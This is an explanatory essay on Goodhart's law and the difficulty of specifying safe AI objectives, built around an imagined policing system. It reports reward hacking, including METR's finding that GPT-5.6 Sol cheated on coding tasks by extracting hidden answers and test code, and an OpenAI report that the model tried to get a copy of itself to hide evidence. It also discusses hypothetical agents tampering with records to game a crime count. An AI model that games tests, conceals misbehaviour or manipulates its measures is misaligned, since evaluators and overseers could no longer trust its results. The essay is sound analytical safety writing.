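*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when extreme scores come from conditions where the usual relation between score and goal no longer holds. In the earlier patrol example, by contrast, that relation is the same for every plan. One cause of extremal Goodhart is a formula that fits only the range people have observed. Suppose a department has tried between one and five daily patrols in a district and found that each prevents about ten burglaries a year. A program that extends this rule will predict that fifty patrols would prevent 500 burglaries a year, even if the district has only 200.

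The relation between a measure and its goal can also change when the measure reaches extreme values. In most of a city, fewer calls to the police mean less crime. Where a gang controls the streets, residents may be too frightened to call, so a department that treats the streets with the fewest calls as the safest could pick some of its most dangerous ones. Better records from ordinary streets would not reveal this. *Embedded Agency* describes this problem, called extremal Goodhart, as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because it involves a sharp change in behaviour.

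*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the measure, or on something connected to it, and so changes how the measure relates to the goal. A police department that makes its phone line hard to reach, or alters its records, lowers the burglary count without preventing any burglaries. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how a reward model can introduce a similar error by learning to favour long answers merely because informative ones tend to be long.

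Even a helpful action can make a measure less reliable. For example, if addiction drives both shoplifting and burglary, a district's shoplifting records will be a good guide to its burglary rate. If the city then opens treatment clinics and both crimes fall, the remaining differences between districts will mostly have other causes. The city will be safer, but shoplifting records will be a poorer guide to burglary.

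*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. Burglars who work out which streets a forecasting program neglects can move there. The people using the measure can also create the problem by attaching a reward to it, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. A city that promotes police commanders for low crime counts gives them a similar incentive to leave crimes unrecorded.

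The mechanisms often occur together. If System C, the imagined agent with control over the phone line, slows the line because its reward depends on reported crime, it is both interfering with a cause of the count and responding to an incentive its designers created, even if it has no hostility towards the city.

### Objectives that leave something out

A city may also measure some of its goals quite accurately and others not at all. *Measuring What Matters* observes that police departments track reported crime intensively but rarely give the same attention to the harms of unnecessary or racially unequal policing. As a result, their assessments can count the benefits of policing and omit these harms.

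In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens when a powerful system optimises an incomplete objective like this. In their model, a person values *L* attributes of the world, but the system's objective includes only *J* of them (*J* < *L*). More of any attribute is always better for the person. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. The system keeps changing the world until its objective is as high as possible.

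Their example is a website that recommends content. It fits a city equally well. Let the city value safety from robbery (*a*), safety from burglary (*b*), liberty (*c*) and trust in the police (*d*), with the same total and the same limit that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use:

$$U = a + b + c + d, \qquad a^2 + b^2 + c^2 + d^2 \le 100$$

Suppose the city starts with *a* and *b* at 1 and *c* and *d* at 7, for a total of 16. System C's reward is *a* + *b*, so it trades liberty and trust for safety. If it does so evenly, the city benefits at first, and the total reaches 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But the reward is still rising, so the system continues until *a* and *b* are about 7.1 and *c* and *d* are 0. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

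The general proof that the omitted attributes end up at their minimum is by contradiction. Suppose the system reached a final state with some liberty left. It could then reduce liberty a little more, use the freed resources to increase safety a little, and score higher, so that state could not have been final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. First, for any level of total value *u*, the set of possible worlds at least as good as *u* must be *compact*, which roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than *u*. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. Among the worlds at least as good as *u*, one scores highest on the incomplete objective. The system can beat that score by reducing the omitted attribute further, which produces a world worse than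 *u*.

Several of these assumptions are doubtful for policing. Liberty and trust would have to keep falling, and every further fall would have to free something useful for safety. In the four-attribute example, falls below zero free nothing, because a negative value uses up resources when squared, so the city can lose no more than the fall to 14.1. The system also gains nothing by restricting people further once the count of reported crimes reaches zero, although by then it may have restricted them severely.

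The model also assumes that the system searches until no improvement is left. System A does not do this, because it only prints a ranked list for a commander. Some changes, such as better street lighting, improve both safety and trust, and a system that stopped after finding those would do no harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that loss is no longer guaranteed if the system leaves the omitted attributes alone, or if people can switch it off in time.

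Adding the missing attributes does not guarantee safety either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on their model and finds conditions under which an objective can still be catastrophic even though it includes exactly the attributes people care about. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a small mistake about one reward can make an objective unsafe if it rewards something that is useful only as a means.

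Suppose designers reward a police program with 100 points for breaking up a gang. They also give it 5 points for every week it keeps an informant in place, because informants help break up gangs. Breaking up the gang ends the informant's placement, and the next chance to break up a gang comes about 100 weeks later. Keeping the informant therefore earns 5 points a week, while breaking up gangs earns about 1. A program that maximizes its average reward will keep the informant and leave the gang alone.

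### Effort that nobody measures

Omitted qualities can also suffer when nobody sacrifices them deliberately, simply because time and attention go elsewhere. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that people with several tasks shift their effort from those that are hard to measure towards those that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the same analysis to AI systems. They start from five axioms:

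1. The quality of the work has at least two dimensions.
2. The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than the work has.
3. The system responds to the evaluation.
4. The system has limited resources.
5. When a system has several tools that can work together, the number of quality dimensions grows with the number of pairs of tools.

In the model, effort *eᵢ* on dimension *i* produces quality *gᵢ*(*eᵢ*), with diminishing returns, and the people in charge give that quality a weight *wᵢ*. The system acts as if its own weights were

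$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers } i \\ (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

where *rᵢ* is the weight in the evaluation and λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives the system's behaviour instead of the real goal. Compared with the true weights, the system undervalues the unmeasured dimensions most. If it still put more effort into one of them than the ideal plan does, it would have to put more effort into all the others as well, and its budget would not allow that. So it puts in less.

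A police officer has 100 hours to divide between solving burglaries, which her department counts, and calming disputes between neighbours, which it does not. If each task yields the square root of the hours she spends on it and both matter equally, the ideal plan is 50 hours on each, for a total value of 14.1. With *r* = 1 and λ = 0.5, she spends 80 hours on burglaries and 20 on disputes, and the total is only 5 per cent below the ideal. With λ = 0.9, she spends 99 hours on burglaries, and the total is 23 per cent below it. Wang and Huang prove that there will be a loss, but it can be small.

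Wang and Huang describe their axioms as undeniable. But their formula for the system's weights is a separate assumption, and it already contains most of the conclusion because it gives unmeasured qualities less than their true weight. The model also assumes that effort on one task does nothing for another, though an officer who settles disputes may hear who has been breaking into houses. Wang and Huang accept that such links reduce the distortion, but not that they remove it. If one measured task is so valuable that the ideal plan devotes every hour to it, the system will do the same and there will be no loss.

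Wang and Huang also use a "distortion index", the system's weight on a quality divided by the quality's true weight. An index below 1 on a measured quality does not always mean that the system will put too little effort into it, although Wang and Huang say it does. If *r* is 0.8 and λ is 0.5 in the officer's case, the index for burglaries is 0.9, but she spends 76 hours on them, well above the ideal 50. She spends too long on them because the index for her other work is lower, at 0.5.

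The fifth axiom also supports the claim that evaluation falls behind as systems gain tools. If each tool and each pair of tools adds one dimension of quality to check, 10 tools create 55 dimensions and 100 tools create 5,050. An organisation that checks five dimensions per tool would cover 91 per cent of them with 10 tools but only 10 per cent with 100.

One option is to give the whole result a single overall score, as a resident might when asked whether life in the district has improved. In Wang and Huang's model, the goal is itself a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities, so a score that matched this sum would produce no distortion. They object that a single score covers only one dimension, but the difficulty is finding a score that responds to everything people care about in the right proportions. Asking for more numbers does not by itself solve this.

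### Police management by numbers

Compstat, the practice of making commanders answer for crime figures, is a large real-world test of such predictions. New York's police began using it in 1994, and it spread to most large American departments. *Metrics Management and Bureaucratic Accountability* (Eckhouse, 2020) uses a model to explain its likely effects. In the model, an officer can idle, do work with guaranteed results, such as minor arrests, or take on a long-term investigation. A supervisor who checks on her cannot tell a stalled investigation from idleness, and penalises both.

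Suppose an officer values idling at 7, minor arrests at 4 and an investigation at 6, and half of all investigations stall. The expected penalty for having nothing to show is the chance of a check multiplied by the size of the penalty.

| Expected penalty | Idling | Minor arrests | Investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 3.5 |

The officer idles when there are no checks, investigates when checks are moderate, and makes minor arrests when they are strict, even though both she and her supervisor would prefer that she investigate. Falsifying records, like making minor arrests, is work with a guaranteed result.

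To test this, Eckhouse collected the dates when large cities adopted Compstat or something similar and combined them with FBI data from 1990 to 2013 for 47 departments. Her regressions compare each city before and after adoption, allowing for changes that affected all cities in a given year.

Manipulation is hard to detect because researchers normally see only the altered records. Eckhouse examined how many rape complaints police departments reported as "unfounded". Some of these classifications are correct, so she looked at whether the share of complaints classified this way changed when a city adopted Compstat. It rose by 1.9 percentage points from an average of 6.8 per cent, an increase of about 28 per cent. The estimate is 1.6 points when she also adjusts for changes in the population's size and racial make-up.

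Better record keeping could have produced the same rise. If so, unfounded reports of car theft and murder should have changed too, but she found no statistically significant change in either. The estimates are not negligible, at up to 0.7 points, but the murder estimate is in the opposite direction.

Minor arrests rose by at least 3,500 a year per city, or about 12 per cent of the median. Including New York raises the estimate to more than 20,000, so the lower figure is a better guide to other cities. Eckhouse found no fall in serious crime, but her estimate, which is close to zero, has a margin of error of several thousand incidents a year in either direction. Hiding crimes would also have lowered the count, so it is harder to argue that Compstat was preventing much serious crime when the count did not fall.

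Defenders of Compstat disagree. City Journal's *Compstat and Its Enemies* credits it with cutting crime in New York by 77 per cent. That figure covers one city after 1994, and without a counterfactual it cannot show how much of the fall Compstat caused. Eckhouse's comparison across cities is better evidence, but something else, such as the cities' politics, may have changed when they adopted the system. Her method also estimates a single average effect for cities that may have used Compstat very differently.

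Averages can hide serious individual cases. In New York in 2002, police under pressure to report weekly falls in crime recorded a series of sexual assaults as trespassing and other minor offences. They recognised the pattern only after the attacker had confessed and a detective searched the old complaints. The altered records had concealed a man who was still attacking people, which is an example of the damage to the process itself that Campbell warned about.

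Police can similarly raise the share of crimes they appear to have solved. Scripps News reported on an investigation that used data from more than 60 police agencies and found that dozens made rape cases look solved when they had only closed them. They used "exceptional clearance", a category for cases in which police know the suspect's identity and have enough evidence for an arrest. In one Baltimore County case, police had a thick file on a man, never arrested him, and still counted the case as cleared.

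### Reward hacking in current AI systems

When an AI system scores well on its stated objective in a way that defeats the purpose, researchers call it *reward hacking*. In a well-known example from 2016, a program learned to get a high score in a racing game without finishing the course. Current systems do something similar on tests of useful work.

METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 to estimate its *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it succeeds at 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

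METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it submitted intermediate work that contained code for revealing the hidden tests. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts:

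| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but this underestimates a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the same credit for finding the answer as for doing the work. Excluding it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considers none of the three resulting figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of others, but it relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

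The test does not show why the model cheats. METR notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often it cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, since OpenAI's monitoring would probably catch more serious problems too. METR would worry more if future models appeared to cheat much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. The rate of detected cheating is a proxy for honesty, and a developer who trains a model to lower that rate will reward better concealment as well as honest work.

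## Whether one narrow goal requires the whole of human values

A developer who catches a system cheating can add a rule against that kind of cheating, but the system may then find another way to cheat. If this never ends, a safe objective for one narrow goal, such as preventing crime, would eventually have to include everything people care about.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known case that one narrow goal requires the whole of human values in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). He imagined the Outcome Pump, a small time machine that resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. The user can also give each outcome its own chance of a reset. If heads causes a reset 99 per cent of the time and tails only 1 per cent, a fair coin will come up tails with odds of 99 to 1.

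In the story, the user's elderly mother is in a burning building. The user is in a wheelchair and cannot go in after her, so he shows the device her photograph and sets it to favour futures in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The device also avoids futures in which the user presses its Regret Button, so a burning beam falls on him before he can reach it.

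If the user forbids explosions, the mother instead falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The user also cares whether she suffers burns or trauma, whether the family dog survives, and whether someone else dies in her place. The user would have to specify each of these concerns and how to weigh it against the others. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

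Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, came to a similar view about asking an AI for a cup of tea. He agrees that a superintelligent AI could make tea without destroying the world, but it would need to distinguish acceptable side effects and trade-offs from unacceptable ones. He thinks an AI that contained so much of human preferences would need very little more to be fully aligned. Telling it to avoid large or dangerous effects does not remove this requirement, because people's values determine which effects count as large or dangerous.

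The argument has four premises:

1. A great many courses of action would achieve the stated goal.
2. Most of the extreme ones damage something that the objective leaves out.
3. Designers cannot list all the bad options in advance.
4. The system is able to find those options.

All four are plausible for System C, the imagined agent that can direct patrols, fund social programmes, run the emergency phone line and draft recording rules. Listing the bad options is hard because, as Donald Hobson remarked, no sharp line separates education from rewiring brains. System C might fund school lessons in self-control, then therapy for offenders, then medication as a condition of release, then an implant that suppresses aggression. Each step is small, but most people would welcome the lessons and be horrified by the implant. An objective that allows the lessons and forbids the implant has to take account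 of consent, dignity and privacy of mind, none of which is about crime.

### How well the premises hold

A system can have an enormous number of options and still need to account for only a few human values. System B, the program that sends out patrols without a commander, can divide 40 patrols among 20 districts in more than a quadrillion ways. Some of these plans would do serious harm by crowding officers into one neighbourhood or abandoning another, but none of them can slow the phone line or medicate anyone. Its designers have to consider fairness between districts and the burden that police stops place on residents, and they can ignore most of the other things people value.

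Whether a system chooses an extreme option also depends on optimisation pressure. Suppose that, without the Outcome Pump, firefighters had a 1 in 10 chance of carrying the mother to a point 20 metres from the building's centre, and an explosion had a 1 in a million chance of throwing her to a point 100 metres from it. If the user asks only that she end up outside, the device is equally likely to keep either future, so rescue remains 100,000 times as likely as the explosion. Now suppose the device is ten times as likely to keep a future for every extra 10 metres. The extra 80 metres multiply the explosion's odds relative to rescue by 100 million, making it 1,000 times as likely as rescue.

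Both instructions use the mother's position as a proxy for her safety, but only the second favours extremes. The first is still not completely safe, because she could satisfy it by falling from a window, which is fairly common in a building fire.

Since designers cannot list every bad option, they can instead list the ones a system may use. Hobson is right that the line between education and rewiring brains is blurred, but a city can stay well away from it. It can approve street lighting, school programmes and voluntary addiction treatment without deciding exactly where treatment becomes coercion. The system then cannot use good ideas that nobody thought to list. It could also carry out an approved action in a harmful way. For example, if System C's reward depends on reported crime, it could design a school programme that teaches children never to call the police.

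Another researcher answered Armstrong with the example of a personal assistant. Alice asks the assistant to help her as much as possible, to avoid anything she would consider catastrophic, and to do nothing when in doubt. A person could meet that request by watching her, asking questions, and acting only when several kinds of evidence suggest that she would approve. Distilling all her preferences into a formula and then maximizing it would be much harder, because the formula would have to be right in every possible situation.

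Armstrong replied with a case in which the AI's actions will determine which of two new AI designs people deploy, and either design would put the world in an unfamiliar situation. The other researcher suggested that the AI should reject such plans and consult its supervisor. It would do nothing by default, so people would have to keep it away from jobs in which inaction is dangerous, such as running a power grid. Running an emergency phone line is another such job, since a caller could die if nobody answers. The Alice example is therefore a good reply to Armstrong's point about tea, but a weaker reply to his point about System C.

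### Learning a person's smaller aims

An AI that acts like a person's assistant would need only part of that person's values. Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes two extremes. In ambitious value learning, the AI learns what a person wants over the very long term, well enough to keep pursuing it if the person dies, or even to rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want. In narrow value learning, it learns the smaller aims the person is pursuing now, such as scheduling an appointment.

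The ambitious approach requires answers to questions that people are unsure or inconsistent about, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's. Christiano expects the narrow approach to achieve more than it first appears to, because people's smaller aims include staying in control of the AI systems they use. An AI that served this aim well would protect people's ability to pursue their other goals without needing a description of them.

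A police department's smaller aims might include answering calls quickly, keeping accurate records and being able to overrule its software. If System C pursued those aims, it would have good reason not to interfere with the phone line or the recording rules, without anyone having to define liberty or dignity for it.

Wei Dai, who has written extensively about alignment, doubts that an AI can learn such aims in isolation. People are good at guessing each other's smaller aims partly because they already have a fair idea of what others ultimately want. Dai asks how an AI could judge the relative value of resources in a new situation without at least a rough idea of what they are for. For example, if a flood closes half the roads in a city, System C may have to decide whether officers should guard shops or deliver medicine, and a record of what the department wanted on ordinary days would be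 of little help.

A defender of the narrow approach granted that the AI would know something about people's deeper values, such as that they do not want to die and probably prefer happiness to suffering. The AI would use this knowledge to interpret their smaller aims, not as a function to maximize. Dai's objection is convincing against a system that knows nothing about human values, but less so against one that acts cautiously and has a rough knowledge of them, which language models now have.

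### Whether language models have already solved the problem

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) separated three achievements that people often confuse: an AI understanding human values, someone specifying them, and an AI caring about them. Specifying them means producing an explicit function that people can consult about the value of any outcome, while caring about them means acting to promote them. An AI that understands human values could still lie about them or stay silent, so understanding is not enough for specification.

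Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, showed that specifying human values was easier than MIRI had suggested. The model gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what its users meant. He expected that people would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good or bad and use its answers as a value function. He expected those answers to be about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgement. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

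In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to his 2007 essay. Without naming Barnett, he denied that the essay had predicted that superintelligent machines would struggle to understand human values. He wrote that its point was the complexity of what people would need to make a superintelligence *want*. A MIRI research agenda that Barnett quotes makes the same distinction by analogy. People can learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but learning this does not turn them against contraception.

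Barnett had already accepted that knowing what people value is different from caring about it, so Yudkowsky's note does not rebut his claim about specification. Barnett is largely right that designers no longer need to list human values. For example, a designer does not have to write down that the mother should be alive, because a language model can already identify a rescue that kills her as a failure.

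The claim is weaker if a powerful system optimises the model's verdicts. Suppose a language model checks System C's plans and wrongly approves only one harmful plan in 10,000, which is probably better than most people would do. If System C generates a million harmful plans, about 100 will pass. If any of those reduces reported crime more than every honest plan does, System C will choose it. Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand better-than-human judgement, and he may be right about a system that proposes a dozen plans. But the accuracy required rises with the number of plans the system can search.

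Another problem is making the AI care. Defenders of Yudkowsky's position argue that training corrects false beliefs more reliably than bad aims. An AI with false beliefs about chemistry will fail at many tasks, whereas one with bad aims may do chemistry perfectly well. Critics reply that developers can penalise bad behaviour during training just as consistently as wrong answers. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the aims a system learns will carry over to situations its training did not cover.

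A year later, Barnett restated his main point as a claim about behaviour, that language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended rather than taking them literally to an extreme. That claim needs qualifying, because GPT-5.6 Sol later cheated in METR's tests even though it could presumably understand that the tasks forbade some of the strategies it used.

### How much information a safe objective needs

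None of these arguments quantifies the information that a safe objective must contain. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) derive a minimum under strong assumptions in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how a system brings them about. Their main example is an AI agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages happen because a safety device shuts down part of the grid when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages, then alters the simulator to keep passing the tests, which creates a risk of a catastrophic blackout.

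In the model, the designer's true reward *r*\* gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The system has a proxy reward *r̂* instead, along with the probability of each outcome under each policy (a complete plan of action). It chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The *contemporary value*, *V*₀, is the best the designer can expect from a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's goals. An untrained robot, for example, will probably fall over and lie there. The *primordial value*, *V̄*, is the best the designer can expect from a very capable system pursuing a goal unrelated to the designer's. A superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world to suit that goal, so this value is close to zero. The designer sets a safety threshold, *V*†, between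 the two baselines, and any expected value below it counts as catastrophic. If the threshold is just below *V*₀, even a slight decline from *V*₀ can be catastrophic.

Theorem 1 states that if the system's expected true reward is at least *V*†, and two independence assumptions hold, then

$$I(r^*; \hat{r}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p} \; d_{KL}\!\left(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger) \,\|\, \text{Bern}(\bar{V} + \bar{\sigma}/2)\right)$$

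The terms are as follows:

- *I*(*r*\*; *r̂*) is the mutual information, the number of bits that the proxy contains about the true reward. If the designer conveys the goal in a message of *k* bits, the proxy cannot contain more than *k* bits about it.
- *p* is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the probability that a capable system could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the system might face.
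- *V̄* + *σ̄*/2 is the baseline term, where *σ̄* is the standard deviation of the true reward when a capable system pursues the best unrelated goal.
- *d*ₖₗ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. The distributions here are those of two weighted coins, which land heads with probabilities *V*† and *V̄* + *σ̄*/2.

For two coins that land heads with probabilities *a* and *b*, the divergence in bits is

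$$a \log_2 \frac{a}{b} + (1-a) \log_2 \frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

With a safety threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term of 0.01, this comes to 2.33 bits. If the most attainable outcome has an attainability of one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 2.3 million bits about the true reward. That is about 290 kilobytes, roughly the size of a short novel in plain text.

Dividing by *p* raises the requirement because the designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be possible. A single safe outcome is useless if the system cannot bring it about, so the designer has to provide alternatives. If each has a one in a million chance of being possible, the designer needs about a million of them.

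| Safety threshold | Baseline term | Attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 290 kilobytes |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 7 kilobytes |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 1 in a million | 700 kilobytes |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 290 megabytes |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a trillion | 290 gigabytes |

Making the baseline term a hundred times smaller multiplies the minimum by only about 2.4, but making attainability a thousand times smaller multiplies it by a thousand. If the designer wants only to avoid the very worst results and sets the threshold at 0.05, the minimum falls by a factor of about 40.

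The theorem is only about the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, which is less than 7 bits if one outcome in a hundred is safe. For their coding agent, Marklund and colleagues write that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. But a terabyte is the length of a complete description of an outcome. Picking out a safe one would take that much information only if safe outcomes were as rare as one in 2 to the power of 8 trillion.

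### What the independence assumptions do

Theorem 1 assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other. Knowing the value of a curfew for men under 25 would then not help the designer predict the value of a curfew for men under 26, and the designer would have to supply information about each separately. But people's values for similar outcomes are related, and so are the values that models learn from people. The theorem also assumes that the value of outcomes is unrelated to which ones the system can bring about. This is doubtful too, since many of the outcomes System C could easily bring about would look much like the present city, which most residents find tolerable.

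Theorem 2 relaxes the first assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, and the values of different groups are independent. The formula stays the same, except that *p* becomes the probability that a capable system could reach some outcome in the most attainable group.

Marklund and colleagues argue that this would not help much. If the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, the group is no more likely to be attainable than a single outcome, and the minimum is still 2.3 million bits. But the result changes if attainability varies within the group. If a group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one in a million chance of being attainable, there is about a 63 per cent chance that the system can reach at least one of them, and the minimum falls to less than 4 bits.

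For crime, one group might be all the futures in which robbery is rare, people move about freely and the police respond to calls. Countless futures fit this description, and a capable system could probably reach at least one. If the minimum is 4 bits, the theorem no longer rules out specifying a safe objective in 4 bits, but 4 bits may not be enough. Marklund and colleagues leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work. Until someone studies those, the theorem gives a clear reason why a safe objective might need a huge amount of information, but not much evidence that a real one does.

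The theorem covers systems that optimise a fixed objective, but developers of current systems often stop training early and then deploy a model that no longer learns. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such a model behaves as though it were optimising an objective. The theorem also gives a number of bits without identifying what they describe. The 2.3 million bits might describe the whole of human values or only the many ways an electricity grid can go wrong.

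### When a crude proxy helps

Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, concerns a system that optimises less hard. It starts from *P*₀, an even mix of the policies that look best before anyone knows anything about the environment or the designer's goals. It then chooses a new mix *P* that maximizes

$$\lambda \, E_P[\hat{r}] - d_{KL}(P \,\|\, P_0)$$

The first part rewards a high expected proxy score, and the second penalises moving away from the starting mix. A larger *λ* means more optimisation pressure. If some of the starting policies might really be better than others, the theorem guarantees that some proxy and some value of *λ* will give a result better than *V*₀. This is true however few bits the proxy contains.

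Suppose a city has two patrol plans that look equally good, but one is really worth 0.6 and the other 0.4. Picking at random gives 0.5 on average. A crude crime count scores one plan 1 and the other 0, and the better plan gets the 1 only 60 per cent of the time, so the count contains just 0.03 bits of information about which plan is better. With *λ* = 1, the program picks the plan that scored 1 73 per cent of the time, and the expected value rises to 0.509.

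With no limit on *λ*, the expected value would be 0.52, since neither plan is dangerous. The limit matters if the starting mix includes a plan that, unknown to anyone, would silence the emergency phone line. Under strong optimisation of the crime count, the program would pick that plan almost every time, but if *λ* is small enough, it would be only slightly more likely to pick that plan than the others.

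The theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy and value of *λ* exist, but it gives designers no method for finding them, and the gain may be as small as in the patrol example. Still, it undermines the idea that a proxy is useless unless it captures everything, because a proxy containing a fraction of a bit of information can be worth having if *λ* is low enough.

### How much a small error costs

A proxy with limited information will be wrong about some things. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* credits Yudkowsky with introducing the idea that human value is *fragile*, meaning that a world optimised for a slightly altered version of it would be worthless to people. In one of his examples, the altered version leaves out only boredom, so the future is one excellent experience repeated forever.

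Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, is not convinced that value is so fragile. The usual examples of this fragility leave out some value entirely, which is an easy mistake when someone spends an hour listing what matters. Someone describing a face might forget the nostrils, but a model trained on photographs usually includes them, even if it gets other details slightly wrong. Grace expects learned values to differ from human values too, but less disastrously.

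She also questions the assumption that one AI takes over suddenly and keeps its values forever. If AI systems gain influence gradually, people can change them, and the result depends on whether corrections keep pace with the systems' growing influence. Companies and political processes already serve aims that differ from the public's, and law and social pressure partly restrain them.

*Fragility of Value* addresses the narrower question of how accurate an objective must be before designers can rule out catastrophe. It defines an objective as catastrophic if human value falls to the lowest possible level as optimisation pressure grows without limit.

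In one example, a program controls two railway switches, which have four possible combinations of settings. People value these combinations at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last makes two trains collide. If a proxy matched the first three values but gave the collision a value of 1, a program that fully optimised the proxy would crash the trains.

If people do not regard any state as perfect, one wrong value is enough to make a proxy catastrophic, however many states there are. Twenty switches have more than a million combinations, and designers would have to rule out an error in every one. If some states do have the maximum value of 1, and people's values take at least three different levels, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about all of the perfect states and at least one other. For example, if 50 states out of 1,000 are perfect, the proxy must be wrong about at least 51.

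When the possible states form a continuous range, no test of average accuracy can rule out catastrophe. For example, a proxy could be within 0.01 of the true value in 99.9 per cent of cases and still give the worst possible state the highest score, if it was wrong only in a tiny region around that state.

These results show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. As *Fragility of Value* acknowledges, the proxy in the continuous case is not very natural, and most natural proxies that pass a strict test should do well. But a system that optimises strongly will seek out whatever its objective overrates, so even a rare error in the objective can determine the outcome.

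A proxy can also include every attribute that people care about but give them the wrong weights. *Fragility of Value* describes a program that runs a restaurant and whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If the weight on the number of meals is high enough, the program will sacrifice satisfaction entirely. In general, the worst such a proxy can do is select the outcome that people value least among those where no attribute can rise without another falling.

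The earlier example of a city that values safety from robbery, safety from burglary, liberty and trust equally shows how the loss grows. Suppose System C starts from the same total of 16 and now cares about all four, but puts too much weight on robbery:

| Weight on robbery, relative to each other attribute | Total value after full optimisation |
|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 20.0 |
| 3 | 17.3 |
| 10 | 12.8 |
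| 1,000 | 10.0 |

Tripling the weight lowers the city's total to about 13 per cent below the best possible, but still leaves the city better off than at the start. With ten times the correct weight, the total is lower than the 14.1 that the city reached when the objective left out liberty and trust. How much value is lost therefore depends on the kind of error. Moderately wrong weights reduce value gradually in this example, while overrating a single disaster in the railway example destroys all of it.

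### Comparing the three policing systems

| | Range of actions | Optimisation pressure | Chance of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | Prints a ranked list of places | Almost none on the crime count | A commander can ignore any list |
| System B | Sends patrols | Limited: follows a fixed rule and retrains on the results | The department can stop it any day, but its own patrols shape the data that would reveal a mistake |
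| System C | Directs patrols, funds programmes, runs the phone line, drafts recording rules, writes to residents | Strong: searches widely for plans that lower reported crime | Poor, because it controls many of the channels through which people would complain |

System A's objective does not need to contain the whole of human values. The designers need a target variable that tracks crime reasonably well, and the commander can weigh liberty and dignity when she decides what officers should do. This depends on her using her judgement, because a commander who follows every list turns System A into something close to System B.

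System B needs somewhat more. A fair division of patrols involves several values besides preventing crime, but only those that patrols can affect, and the department can find many of them by asking what patrols do to people. System B's mistakes can last a long time if nobody checks them against independent data, but a mistake about patrols will not lead it to medicate residents or rewrite the crime statistics.

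The equivalence nearly holds for System C. The system can affect most parts of city life, searches hard for ways to lower the count, and can weaken people's ability to notice and correct mistakes. A safe objective would therefore have to cover nearly everything residents care about, and because residents disagree about what public safety includes, designers would also have to decide whose view to use. Designers could reduce the problem without adding to the objective by removing the system's control of the phone line and the recording rules, or by limiting how hard it searches.

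Even a complete account of human values would also leave some difficulties in specifying a proxy. It could settle how much a burglary matters compared with an unnecessary search, but not how many burglaries took place or how many a programme prevented. Commanders whose promotion depended on crime records would still have a reason to alter them.

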